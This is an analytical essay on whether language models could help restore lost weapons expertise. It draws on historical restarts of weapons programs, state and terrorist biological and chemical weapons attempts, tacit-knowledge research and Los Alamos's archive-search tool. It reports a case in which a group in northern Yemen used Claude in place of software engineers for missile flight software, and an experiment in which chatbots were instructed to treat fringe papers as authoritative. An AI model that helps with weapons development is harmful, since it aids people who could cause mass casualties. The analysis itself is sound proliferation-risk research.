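Britain started building its last Vanguard submarine in 1993 and the first of the next class, the Astute, in 2001. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness survived the eight-year gap, and the Vanguard boats were in service, but many experienced designers and builders had retired or found other work. In 2003, with the project in serious trouble, the government renegotiated the contract and the shipyard got help from Electric Boat, an American company that builds nuclear submarines. HMS Astute entered service in 2010, about five years late. The first three boats cost over £1 billion more than planned.

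The Americans knew how to design and build a modern submarine because their own country had kept doing it. They had not built the earlier British submarines, so they could not have been drawing on memories of that program. In this case, living people still had the missing know-how, but many of them worked for a foreign company.

Lost skill was one of several causes of the trouble. The Astute was a new design, the shipyard was adopting new design software, and the original contract had left the builder with more risk than it could manage. Electric Boat helped with management as well as engineering, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from restored technical skill.

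### Comparing the cases

| Case | Gap | Time and cost of the restart | Main kind of missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 10 years | 8 years from first plans to production; $69 million over plan | Never known to anyone, made worse by thin records and departures |
| Stinger | About 18 years without American orders | About 30 months expected; $624 million, including the missiles | Known to living people but unrecorded |
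| Plutonium cores | Nearly 37 years without steady production | Unfinished; over $22 billion for one of the two sites | Unclear |
| Astute submarines | 8 years between first starts | About 5 years late; over £1 billion over plan | Probably known to living people, many of them abroad |

A language model could most obviously help with knowledge that was recorded but scattered, but there is no good evidence that scattered records were the main obstacle in any of these cases. The plutonium cores are the most likely exception, because so many documents survive from Rocky Flats, but most of the evidence that would settle the question is secret.

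Problems caused by something the original makers never knew may be more common than the table suggests. Outsiders know about the one in the Fogbank case only because NNSA's difficulties became severe enough to justify a thorough investigation, and Los Alamos then published part of the answer. A team that gets past such a problem by luck, or by changing the design, may never identify the cause. The other programs could have had several such problems without the public hearing about them.

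### Rich states with examples to study

All four restarts took place in wealthy countries whose weapons institutions had never closed. NNSA could use several laboratories and factories, as well as commercial companies. Raytheon knew which retirees to call, and Britain had an ally willing to send experts. These governments could also tolerate delays of years because older weapons remained in service while they worked.

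They also had finished products to examine or reuse. The Navy still had W76 warheads containing the original Fogbank, the Army had old Stingers, and the United States had thousands of plutonium cores. When NNSA couldn't make a material for the B61, it recovered some from retired bombs. A state that had disarmed thoroughly would have no weapons to take apart.

On the other hand, these cases may make restarts look harder than they usually are. Auditors and journalists write about programs that run late, and a factory that smoothly resumes production after ten years attracts little attention. Restarts that governments gave up on may also be missing, which would make restarts look easier than they are. Four cases, one of them unfinished, are too few to establish a typical delay or a success rate.

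Fogbank is probably the most useful comparison for the government with an archive and no staff, because most of the original experts had gone. But NNSA had a pilot plant and a functioning weapons complex, and it was trying to relearn how to make a single material, whereas a disarmed state would have to relearn how to make a whole weapon.

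## What lack of skill explains in biological programs and nonstate attempts

The governments that restarted weapons production could draw on retired staff, allies or finished weapons. Biological weapons programs and terrorist groups have usually had fewer of these advantages, so they are better evidence of how far people can get with documents, money and general scientific training. But they also had many problems besides lack of skill, so it is easy to blame too much on missing tacit knowledge.

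### A transfer inside the Soviet program

In the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, a Russian institute designed two weapons and sent them to other sites for production. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the production sites received extensive protocols and samples, but their staff could not make the weapons until people from the institute came to help.

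The job took five years at one site, Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. A team from the Russian institute worked alongside the local staff and filled the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the process to the site then took another three years of experiments and tests, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

Something similar might happen if a theatre company sent its script, costumes and lighting plan to a company in another city. The new cast might not be able to make the play work until the original director came to rehearsals. Even then, they would have to adapt it to a different stage, and the audience would see a somewhat different play.

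Ben Ouagrham-Gormley infers that documents were not enough. That seems right, and samples were not enough either. The staff made progress when experienced people arrived, as one would expect if the staff had lacked skill.

But three of the five years came after the visitors had filled those gaps, so know-how that the institute's staff had and the documents lacked can explain at most about two years of the delay. For the other three years, nobody knew how to do the job at Stepnogorsk, and the staff had to learn by trial and error. That is closer to reinvention than to recovery, because even a perfect record of the original work would not have contained the answers.

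### Other explanations for the five years

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself lists the difference between the sites as one of the causes. This difference supports her view that documents were not enough, but it has little to do with tacit knowledge, because instructions written for one place can fail in another even if their writers recorded everything they knew.

Secrecy is another possibility, since the Soviet Union continued its program illegally after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Whoever wrote the protocols may have left things out deliberately, or the staff at Stepnogorsk may not have been free to ask questions. Knowledge missing for these reasons would be relational, in Collins's terms, and a fuller document could have supplied it.

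Bad management could also have made the documents less useful. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* and includes her reply. The book describes how central planning, shortages and political interference led Soviet staff to focus on "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results. If a protocol described what staff were supposed to do instead of what they actually did, the visitors may have been needed mainly to correct it. They may also have had the authority to change a procedure that local staff had to follow.

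Soviet dysfunction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, notes that the United States, which did not have Soviet central planning, also had long delays and repeated failures when it moved biological weapons work between sites and teams.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley spent more than a decade on this research, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, and interviewed former participants. Their accounts are good evidence that the visit happened and that the work went better afterwards, but weaker evidence of what the visitors contributed. People who live through a failure can be wrong about its cause, as the Glasgow physicists were about their sapphire.

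### Skill and management in other programs

The book compares the American and Soviet programs with smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Its main argument is that organisation, management and politics determine how well a program can acquire and use knowledge. On this view, a program's leaders often cause its lack of skill.

Some biological weapons programs had problems that more training would not have solved. Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime soon replaced many of the scientists with party loyalists. South Africa's program was completely free of political and military control, and its director used that freedom to divert its resources for personal gain.

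Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book, asks how the Soviet program achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. He suggests that the program's great size may have helped by giving scientists room to avoid interference from Moscow. She replies that some directors and politicians overcame the obstacles, but that their achievements did not spread to the rest of the program. Her explanation may well be true, but it is hard to test because it attributes failures to bad management and successes to exceptional managers.

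Hymans also complains that the book never clearly defines success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that she means a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard the American and Soviet programs succeeded, and the other three failed.

How reassuring the failures are depends heavily on the standard for success. Hymans points out that South Africa's program did produce the assassination weapons its leaders had asked for. He also argues that an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979, years before the Soviet program had a weapon that met its requirements, could have killed tens of thousands of people in other circumstances. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley correctly replies that an accident is not a weapon, but this doesn't fully answer the worry, because a group that only wants to kill people may need less skill than an army that wants a reliable weapon.

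### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the most important nonstate case. Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), describes a cult with tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, which recruited some of Japan's best-educated young people. Its biological program failed, but its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people.

For years, researchers knew little about that failure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says that most analysis had dealt with the chemical attacks or the cult's strange beliefs. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, then led a multi-year study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, which was published in 2011 as *Aum Shinrikyo*. His team interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row. These interviews are unusually direct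 evidence, although prisoners recalling events from more than a decade earlier may have forgotten things or had reasons not to be fully truthful.

Danzig thought skill was an important part of the explanation. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that biological work requires a "hands-on feel", whereas "appropriately trained" people can do chemical work by following a recipe.

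Aum's chemical and biological programs had the same leader, source of money and need for secrecy. Those shared conditions can't by themselves explain why only the chemical program killed people, so a difference in the skills required is one plausible explanation. But the cult may also have put its better people or more of its effort into the chemical work, and the two fields differ in many other ways.

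The comparison also weakens a simple version of the skill argument, because the chemists needed training too, and Aum could recruit people who had it. Ordinary universities and companies had already taught them much of what they needed, just as civilian laboratories trained many of the people in national nuclear programs.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on how Aum was run. According to Egert's summary of her book, the cult shared several faults with the Iraqi and South African programs. It chose people for loyalty rather than expertise, its leaders had delusions about what they could achieve, and fear and violence drove research decisions. Aum also lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security reasons.

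Aum's move is the closest the nonstate record comes to a case of decay. The cult had built up some know-how and lost part of it when secrecy forced it to move. But Aum had few of the things a lapsed state program might still have, such as an archive of successful work or veterans who had once produced a working weapon.

### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda's leaders became interested in unconventional weapons partly because of their enemies' warnings. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the group's deputy leader, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses this remark to argue that exaggerated warnings can encourage attempts. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, by contrast, speculated that American talk about how easy biological weapons were to make was a trick to waste terrorists' time.

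Before the September 11 attacks, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist whom Pakistan had removed from its program in 1999. Mahmood sketched a bomb design. Bin Laden said he already had the necessary nuclear material. Bergen thinks this claim was almost certainly false, and comments that drawing a bomb falls far short of building one.

This case is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because al-Qaeda seems to have lacked almost everything else as well. It had no suitable material or industrial facilities, so even experienced designers would have had nothing to build with, and it lost its base in Afghanistan within months of the September 11 attacks.

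At its height, the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters, collected taxes and ruled more people than live in New York City. It used crude chemical weapons, but CTC Sentinel concludes that it could not create an effective program of its own. A lack of money or recruits does not convincingly explain this failure, but the group was fighting several armies at once, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that such groups lack the calm and stability that Aum enjoyed for years.

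Nonstate groups do not seem to have lacked general education either. Bergen and Swati Pandey studied 79 people involved in five major attacks by jihadist groups. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog later found that engineering was by far the most common subject among university-educated militants. An engineering degree shows that someone can learn technical work, but it doesn't provide experience in weapons work or colleagues who have it.

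### The 2001 letters

In October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, was solely responsible. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial, so no court tested that conclusion.

If the FBI was right, Ivins carried out the anthrax attacks without an organisation, a large budget or followers, but with years of specialised experience. Aum, which had plenty of money and people, failed at biological weapons. The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that skill made the difference.

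But Ivins also had access to highly secure government laboratories, so we can't separate the effect of his expertise from the effect of his access. Either one alone might not have been enough. The letters are also weak evidence about whether one expert could make a weapon capable of mass casualties, because nobody knows whether the sender was trying to.

For the same reason, the case is weak evidence about what a language model could do for a novice, who might get some of an expert's knowledge from the model but could not get an expert's job from it.

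### How much of each outcome was due to skill

The table compares the conditions in the four cases that bear most directly on skill.

| Case | Money | Relevant skill at the start | Time | Secrecy | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet site at Stepnogorsk | State funding | Technical staff without the designers' experience | Five years | Strict | Central control and political interference |
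| Aum's biological program | Access to the cult's hundreds of millions of dollars | Science graduates with little or no weapons experience | Several years | Forced it to relocate | Chose people for loyalty |
| Al-Qaeda before late 2001 | Far less than a state | Contact with one former nuclear scientist | Cut short by war | In hiding | Interested, but with an unrealistic idea of the task |
| The 2001 letters, if the FBI is right | A government laboratory's facilities | A career specialist | Years of earlier experience | Hidden from colleagues | One person |

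Nobody can say what percentage of these failures lack of skill explains. Suppose a café fails because the owner can't cook, the street has no passers-by and the rent is too high. If any one of these problems was enough to close it, asking whether bad cooking caused 30% or 60% of the failure makes little sense. It is more useful to ask whether the café would have survived with a good cook and everything else unchanged.

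At Stepnogorsk, having the designers there from the beginning would probably have saved up to two years. Experienced people might have made a large difference to Aum's biological program, but only if Asahara had listened to them. They would have made almost no difference to al-Qaeda without materials and a place to work. In the case of the letters, the attacker had the skill, and removing either the skill or the access would probably have prevented the attack.

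*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that secrecy restricts how knowledge spreads inside a program. Secrecy may therefore be the reason that the skill never developed, so it is misleading to list secrecy and lack of skill as competing explanations.

Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, criticises analysts for concentrating on materials and equipment and neglecting the social setting in which people use them, an approach she calls a "technological frame". Her 2013 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* reaches conclusions similar to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. But Eden and colleagues describe Vogel as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, so Vogel's conclusions shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

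A language model might make up for some missing skill by helping a group train people or diagnose a problem. It seems much less likely to fix management problems, such as a violent leader who won't tolerate bad news or a covert organisation that keeps its members from talking freely to each other. But a model might let a group use fewer people, and a smaller group has less to manage and fewer secrets to keep from its own members.

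### A durable barrier or a fragile one

This record can be read as evidence that lack of skill is a lasting barrier. States with large budgets struggled to move work from one site to another, and Aum's biological program failed even though the group had money and scientists. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes predictions by several senior public figures and political scientists that a mass-casualty attack with an unconventional weapon would occur within five or ten years. By the time of the review, about 25 years had passed since Aum was active, and Bergen still finds no successful attack of this kind in 2026. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that each new technology since the 1980s has brought similar warnings that untrained people would soon be able to make biological weapons.

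The other reading is that the barrier is fragile. Aum, a cult with no state behind it, killed 13 people with a chemical weapon. If the FBI is right, one government employee killed five people with a biological one. Both Aum and the Islamic State were badly run or under attack, and the next group might be neither. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself says that biological weapons are "not unfeasible" and that what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another. She was responding to Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, who had suggested that governments might let their enemies waste effort on weapons that won't work.

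There are too few cases to decide between these readings. If every serious attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is:

(1 − p)^n

Suppose there have been five serious attempts. If each had a 10% chance of success, all five would fail about 59% of the time. If each had a 30% chance, all five would still fail about 17% of the time. So five failures would be likely if the barrier is high, but not very surprising if it is much lower.

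Real attempts are neither identical nor independent, and nobody knows how many there have been. Some groups may have given up early without anyone noticing, which would make the true success rate lower than it looks. Many others probably never tried. Bergen observes that terrorists have mostly stayed with familiar conventional methods, so the small number of unconventional attacks partly reflects choice rather than ability.

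A more basic limitation is that nearly all of these groups were trying to acquire expertise they had never had, rather than recover it. The Soviet transfer is more relevant to a government with an archive because the staff at Stepnogorsk had the documents, but they could also send for the people who wrote them.

### Missile projects in northern Yemen

Almost all of this evidence predates capable language models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude, the company's language model, while working on three missile projects. Anthropic did not say which organisation the group belonged to. SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the territory, so the group may have had support from something close to a government.

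Anthropic says the group used Claude "in place of human software engineers" to develop flight software. The members ran several copies of the model at once and gave them different jobs, including writing code, checking it and doing research. In this and three similar cases, Anthropic found that the users already had access to the weapons hardware and expertise in it.

The group test-fired one guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The company banned the accounts it connected to the group, but says the members had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

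This is substitution, since the group used Claude to do work that would otherwise have required software engineers. It is not evidence that Claude taught anyone to build a rocket. One would also expect a model to help most with work like programming, where attempts take little time or money.

The failed test doesn't prove that the software was bad, because new rockets often fail, even when experienced engineers build them. Outsiders can't calculate how much Claude helped, because nobody knows how well the group would have done with its own programmers or with freely available software. Anthropic could see the group's conversations with Claude but had a limited view of the rest of the program.

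Even so, the case suggests that a model can help groups that are neither complete beginners nor well-equipped states. This group had some of the skills it needed and used Claude for one it lacked. According to Anthropic, it did so without the company's most capable models. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, expects more such cases because AI spreads expertise and capability. That seems reasonable for software, but whether it extends to biological work is a separate question, since the Yemen group was working on missiles.

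### Possible and plausible

A month before Anthropic's report, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argued in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that nightmare scenarios had taken over American policy on unconventional weapons. They complain that hypothetical AI-enabled biological weapons dominate the headlines while Russia continues to use a chemical weapon in Ukraine and China's military rethinks biological warfare. They say that after September 11, people from neighbouring fields became the authorities, and their untested scenarios drew attention away from those who understood the weapons and the terrorists.

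The history of Aum and the Islamic State gives many reasons why a terrorist might still fail with a model's help. A common argument overlooks these reasons and treats disaster as likely because a model can answer a difficult question that a terrorist might ask. A plausible scenario would have to specify who the people are, what they can already do, where they would work and who would manage them.

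But the argument is mainly about how governments should divide their attention, and it can't show that AI makes no difference to what a group can do. Past failures are a good guide to the future only if conditions stay similar, and people disagree about whether they have. Bergen was sceptical of the panic about terrorist weapons after September 11, but he thinks AI and synthetic biology may now lower the barriers. He quotes Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, on the tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A government may also reasonably spend something on an unlikely event if the harm would be great enough.

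The Yemen case gives some support to both sides. Anthropic caught a group with relevant experience using AI for an ordinary part of a conventional weapons project. That is much closer to the "current trends" that Arnold and Mauroni want officials to study than to a worst-case scenario. But it also shows that people are already using AI to help develop weapons.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, reports that AI developers and government AI institutes now consider a major AI-enabled terrorist attack a credible concern. Their concern is not independent evidence that an attack will happen. The paper's nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one might occur are more useful, because later events can test them.

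Arnold and Mauroni also describe a loss of expertise inside the US government. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019, and a yearly conference that brought technical and policy staff together stopped after 2023. The specialists may still be available, but they have fewer chances to learn from one another. AI companies now hold some of the best information about weapons projects. Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to discover this kind of work, often by examining recovered hardware. An AI company can now see part of this work while it is still going on, but may need help from weapons specialists to judge how serious it is.

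## Whether a language model can supply tacit knowledge

The group in northern Yemen used Claude mainly in place of programmers. It is much less clear that a model could have given Aum's biologists or the staff at Stepnogorsk the know-how they lacked. Some researchers think people can put nearly all such know-how into words, so a model can supply it. Others think people can learn it only by working with someone who has it.

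### The case that words are enough

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, the final version of the paper they first released that June, make the case for words. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. "Tacit knowledge" is a label for several separate abilities that a technical project needs.
2. People can describe each of these abilities in words.
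3. Language models can produce accurate descriptions of them.
4. So a lack of tacit knowledge will not reliably stop someone who has a capable model.

For step 2, they cite past efforts to document laboratory work and a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself to build a bomb before a 2011 attack. For step 3, they held dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged the models' guidance accurate.

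*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary by a University of Virginia researcher, describes the Norwegian as a man with no formal scientific training who learned mainly from online sources. Written instructions weren't enough. He also had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems.

This is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes do difficult technical work without a teacher. It is weaker evidence that the work needs no tacit knowledge, because the Norwegian may have acquired some through troubleshooting, just as someone who learns to juggle from a book gains a skill that isn't in the book. If so, he reinvented what he needed, and a model would matter mostly by making reinvention quicker.

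He also succeeded more than ten years before ChatGPT existed. If his case is convincing, it suggests that people can manage with web search and persistence, which leaves less for a model to add. A model might still help people who would otherwise have given up. Because Brent and McKelvey chose someone who succeeded, the case can't show how many others tried the same thing and failed.

Inferring from explosives to biology is also a big step. Brent and McKelvey argue that the Norwegian's work was more complex than some standard laboratory work in biology. But complex work doesn't necessarily require much tacit knowledge. Assembling a wardrobe takes dozens of steps but very little feel, while poaching an egg takes few steps but more feel. After interviewing members of Aum, Danzig thought that chemical and biological work differed in this way, with biological work requiring more feel.

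The definition also has a problem. According to the Virginia summary, Brent and McKelvey treat know-how as tacit only until somebody puts it into words. Writing something down then shows that this particular thing is no longer tacit, but not what know-how remains unexpressed. People also often don't write down what they could, as the cancer biology project found. A model that learned from the papers in that project would have the same gaps unless it could guess the missing details.

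Brent and McKelvey also say that safety tests overlook how much a model can help people who are already skilled. This point deserves more attention than the Norwegian case, because a government with an archive would hire skilled people, and most objections to AI as a teacher concern novices.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The companies were acting under uncertainty and had not found that the models would help.

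### Instructions, errors and local conditions

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers arguments of this kind in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She accepts that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems, but doubts that novices can gain laboratory skill by reading instructions, because instructions are still explicit knowledge.

She is right about reading, but a user can also practise. A driving instructor's words are also explicit knowledge, and they help because the learner is driving. If SecureBio is right that supervision cuts the time to learn a manual technique from weeks to days, good advice speeds up practice a lot but doesn't replace it. It is harder to say how close a model comes to a human supervisor, who can watch the learner's hands and notice mistakes the learner would never think to report.

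She supports her objection that novices can't tell good advice from bad by citing recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert would have missed. Such errors matter more when the user takes longer to discover them. Someone who gets bad advice about a dripping tap will know within minutes because the tap still drips, but someone who gets bad advice about pruning an apple tree may wait a year for the poor crop and then blame the weather. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a novice still can't identify those that remain and may be less inclined to look for them.

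Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that users have to adapt instructions to local conditions. The staff at Stepnogorsk had to do this even though the weapon's designers had come to help in person, so the objection applies to human teachers almost as much as to models. A model might do better in one respect, because it can draw on what people have written about many sites. But it depends on what the user tells it, and the user may not know what to mention, just as the visitors in Collins's laser study didn't know what to ask.

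Her most important objection to the demonstration with the three 2024 models is about its scope. She says most assessments look at an early stage of a weapon's development, although later stages need different skills and somebody has to make all the parts fit together. Even accurate guidance on one task is weak evidence about a whole program. She wants researchers to watch scientists who use AI in their ordinary work and record where they get stuck. Laboratory trials have begun to do something similar with novices.

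### What experts learn by talking

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objections mostly concern the person who receives the advice. Collins and Thorne (2026) ask in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* whether the model has the right knowledge.

Their main evidence is an episode from Collins's long study of physicists who detect gravitational waves. He sent a small group of them a paper in which a physics professor claimed that the standard type of detector couldn't work. They agreed that it looked professional, and one praised the scientific writing, but they decided not to read it closely. The reasons they gave Collins included that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that the paper was a typical example of an outdated kind of crankiness.

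Collins and Thorne call this judgement collective tacit knowledge. Physicists pick it up over years of conversation in small groups of experts who trust each other. Language models learn mostly from writing and do not take part in these conversations. Collins and Thorne admit that a model might reach similar verdicts from written clues, such as who cites whom. They doubt that physicists would accept this as a replacement, because a rule based on what is common in the literature would also exclude every radical new idea.

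Collins and Thorne go further and argue that when models seem to get cleverer, what has changed is what people have written. Their example is a trick version of a famous probability puzzle, which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 but models got right about a year later. They think this happened because people had discussed the mistake online or developers had corrected it by hand. They invented another version, which models again answered very differently from people, and predicted that models would soon catch up in the same way.

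More recent evidence weakens this part of their argument. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, that came out of work with an AI model in July 2026. Nobody had written the answer down for the model to copy. However, anyone can check that counterexample with a short calculation. The physicists had no such test for the professor's paper and had to decide whether it was worth their time. The narrower claim, that models lack a community's sense of what to take seriously, is therefore easier to defend than the broad one.

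How far that claim applies to weapons depends on the field. Collins and Thorne say that in some sciences, such as molecular biology, researchers agree so completely about methods that progress mostly means solving set puzzles, and they see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute. They still think such work rests on tacit knowledge, but their argument is less reassuring about biology than one might expect from Collins's earlier work.

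This argument seems much stronger for nuclear weapons design, which a few dozen people learned from one another in secret. Very little of what they told one another can have reached a public model. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model in an expert community so that it could learn from speech, as Collins did among physicists for 45 years. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins also lacks. The model would need a community whose members are still talking, so a government could use this method to preserve the judgement of people in a working program, but not to recover that of a program's members after they have died.

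### Which documents to believe

A related experiment shows why this kind of judgement matters to someone with an archive. In *Large Language Models Eroding Science Understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two custom chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They gave each one ten papers on a topic in physics, all from a website for work outside the mainstream, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream science. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and nobody retrained the model.

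Physicists then marked the answers out of ten. They mostly gave the ordinary version of the model between 7 and 9, and the altered versions zero or close to it. The altered versions' answers were just as fluent, and Collins and colleagues expect that these answers would convince most non-specialists.

The instructions made this result almost inevitable, so it doesn't show that a model would be fooled if its users asked it to look for contradictions. But an archive tool that keeps to its documents has a similar weakness. A weapons archive may contain abandoned ideas, requirements that no longer apply, as in the B61 case, or results that somebody faked to please a superior. A veteran would remember which reports everyone ignored, but a model would have to work that out from the files. If the files don't show it, neither the model nor a newly hired user may notice.

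### Having knowledge and passing it on

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, in a technical sense that comes from the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody has written the rule into it, but a single internal mechanism produces all the answers that follow the rule. A system that memorised each answer separately would not qualify.

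Researchers can tell these apart by interfering with the mechanism. Budding's main example is a study by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's internal connections to change where it placed the Eiffel Tower. When they changed the location from Paris to Berlin, the model changed its answer about the location and also wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. This suggests that one stored association lay behind many different answers, which is what Davies's definition requires. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and stresses that nobody can simply read such knowledge off by looking inside the model.

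Budding and Collins mean different things by "tacit", so they don't really contradict each other. The location of the Eiffel Tower, which any tourist can write down, counts as tacit for Budding because of how the model stores it. Collins uses the word for what people have been unable to write down. Budding's argument shows that a model can have working knowledge that nobody wrote into it as a rule, but not that models have a physicist's judgement or a glassblower's touch.

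Even if a model had such judgement, it might not be able to pass it on. Native speakers of English know that "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" doesn't, but few can explain why. To teach a person, a model would have to put its knowledge into words, and the person would have to be able to learn from those words. Otherwise the user would get good answers without becoming any better at the work. Such substitution might be enough for the user's purposes, but the ability would disappear if they lost access to the model.

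Chuma and colleagues think this is already happening in mathematics. They say the strongest systems choose what to try using learned judgements that no one can state, and they call the results "rootless" because people can check them but nobody understands them from experience. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that people who get results by prompting often can't answer questions about them. Their account of the problem is more persuasive than their proposed remedy, because the remedy is a type of computer memory sold by a company that employs two of the four authors.

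In two studies, AI help seems to have left people with less skill. After using AI routinely for a few months, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it than they had before they started using it. Programmers who learned a new software library with AI understood it less well than those who learned without. The colonoscopy study was observational, so something other than AI use may have contributed to the decline. Still, a government that wanted its staff to regain an old skill, and not just to finish a job, couldn't assume they would learn it by using a model.

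### Learning from records of people at work

There is better evidence that a model can pass on knowledge when it has been trained on records of skilled people's work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Its developers had trained it on past chats, with information about which had gone well.

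Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster and their quality fell a little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everybody else. Some of the gain lasted when the assistant was down, so the agents had apparently learned something from it.

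*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model can put unspoken skill into words. The study used 700 real conversations in which an online maths tutor was helping a child who had just made a mistake. Experienced teachers had written what they would have said next. In earlier research, interviews with four expert tutors about their own thinking had produced a three-step guide.

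Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to the model GPT-4o and asked it to work out the steps in the experts' thinking. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave them one of several guides or none, and had each person reply to five mistakes. The final analysis included 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. Cho and colleagues compared its scores with those of eight experienced tutors on a sample of conversations.

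| Guide the novices received | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Model's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices who used the model's unrestricted guide scored about as well as the experts, and half a point better than novices who used the experts' own guide. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell.

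That interpretation may be too strong. The model's advantage over the experts' guide came from more caring replies, with no clear difference in usefulness. The experts' guide did mention encouragement, but only as one option in a long list, while the model's guide made it a separate step. When Cho and colleagues limited the model to three steps, its advantage disappeared. So the model may have written a better guide without discovering much that the experts couldn't put into words. The experiment measured replies straight after people had read the guide, so it can't show whether they kept the skill.

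Even so, this is evidence against a strict reading of the sceptical argument's fourth premise, that a model can supply only what the records contain or imply. The conversations implied the useful guide without stating it anywhere, and the model still found it, so what records "imply" may include quite a lot.

Both studies had unusually good records, though. Customer support and online tutoring take place in text, so a transcript captures nearly everything the expert did. A transcript of a surgeon during an operation would miss most of the skill. The studies also had hundreds or thousands of records, including weaker performances for comparison. A lapsed program might have left polished reports of what its staff decided, but not of the situations they faced, the options they rejected or what a beginner would have done instead.

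### Searching the files

The most obvious use for a model is finding knowledge that is recorded but scattered, and some weapons laboratories already use AI for this. *Fetching for Knowledge* (Bartman, 2026), an article in Los Alamos's magazine, describes Terrier, a tool that helps the laboratory's staff search eight decades of classified documents, including records from Rocky Flats. The program's manager says a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue them all. Language models now summarise the documents and pick out keywords, and staff can search more than two million of them by typing questions into a chatbot, which answers with results from the documents instead of a general reply.

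Los Alamos has not published any measure of how often Terrier finds the right document or whether its users do better work. The tool has also relied on weapons experts, whom a program that had shut down wouldn't have. Its developers first interviewed experts to map how the important ideas fit together, and experts can still review what the models extract. The project's technical lead says that most of the people who created the information have left, but Los Alamos never lost all its experts at once.

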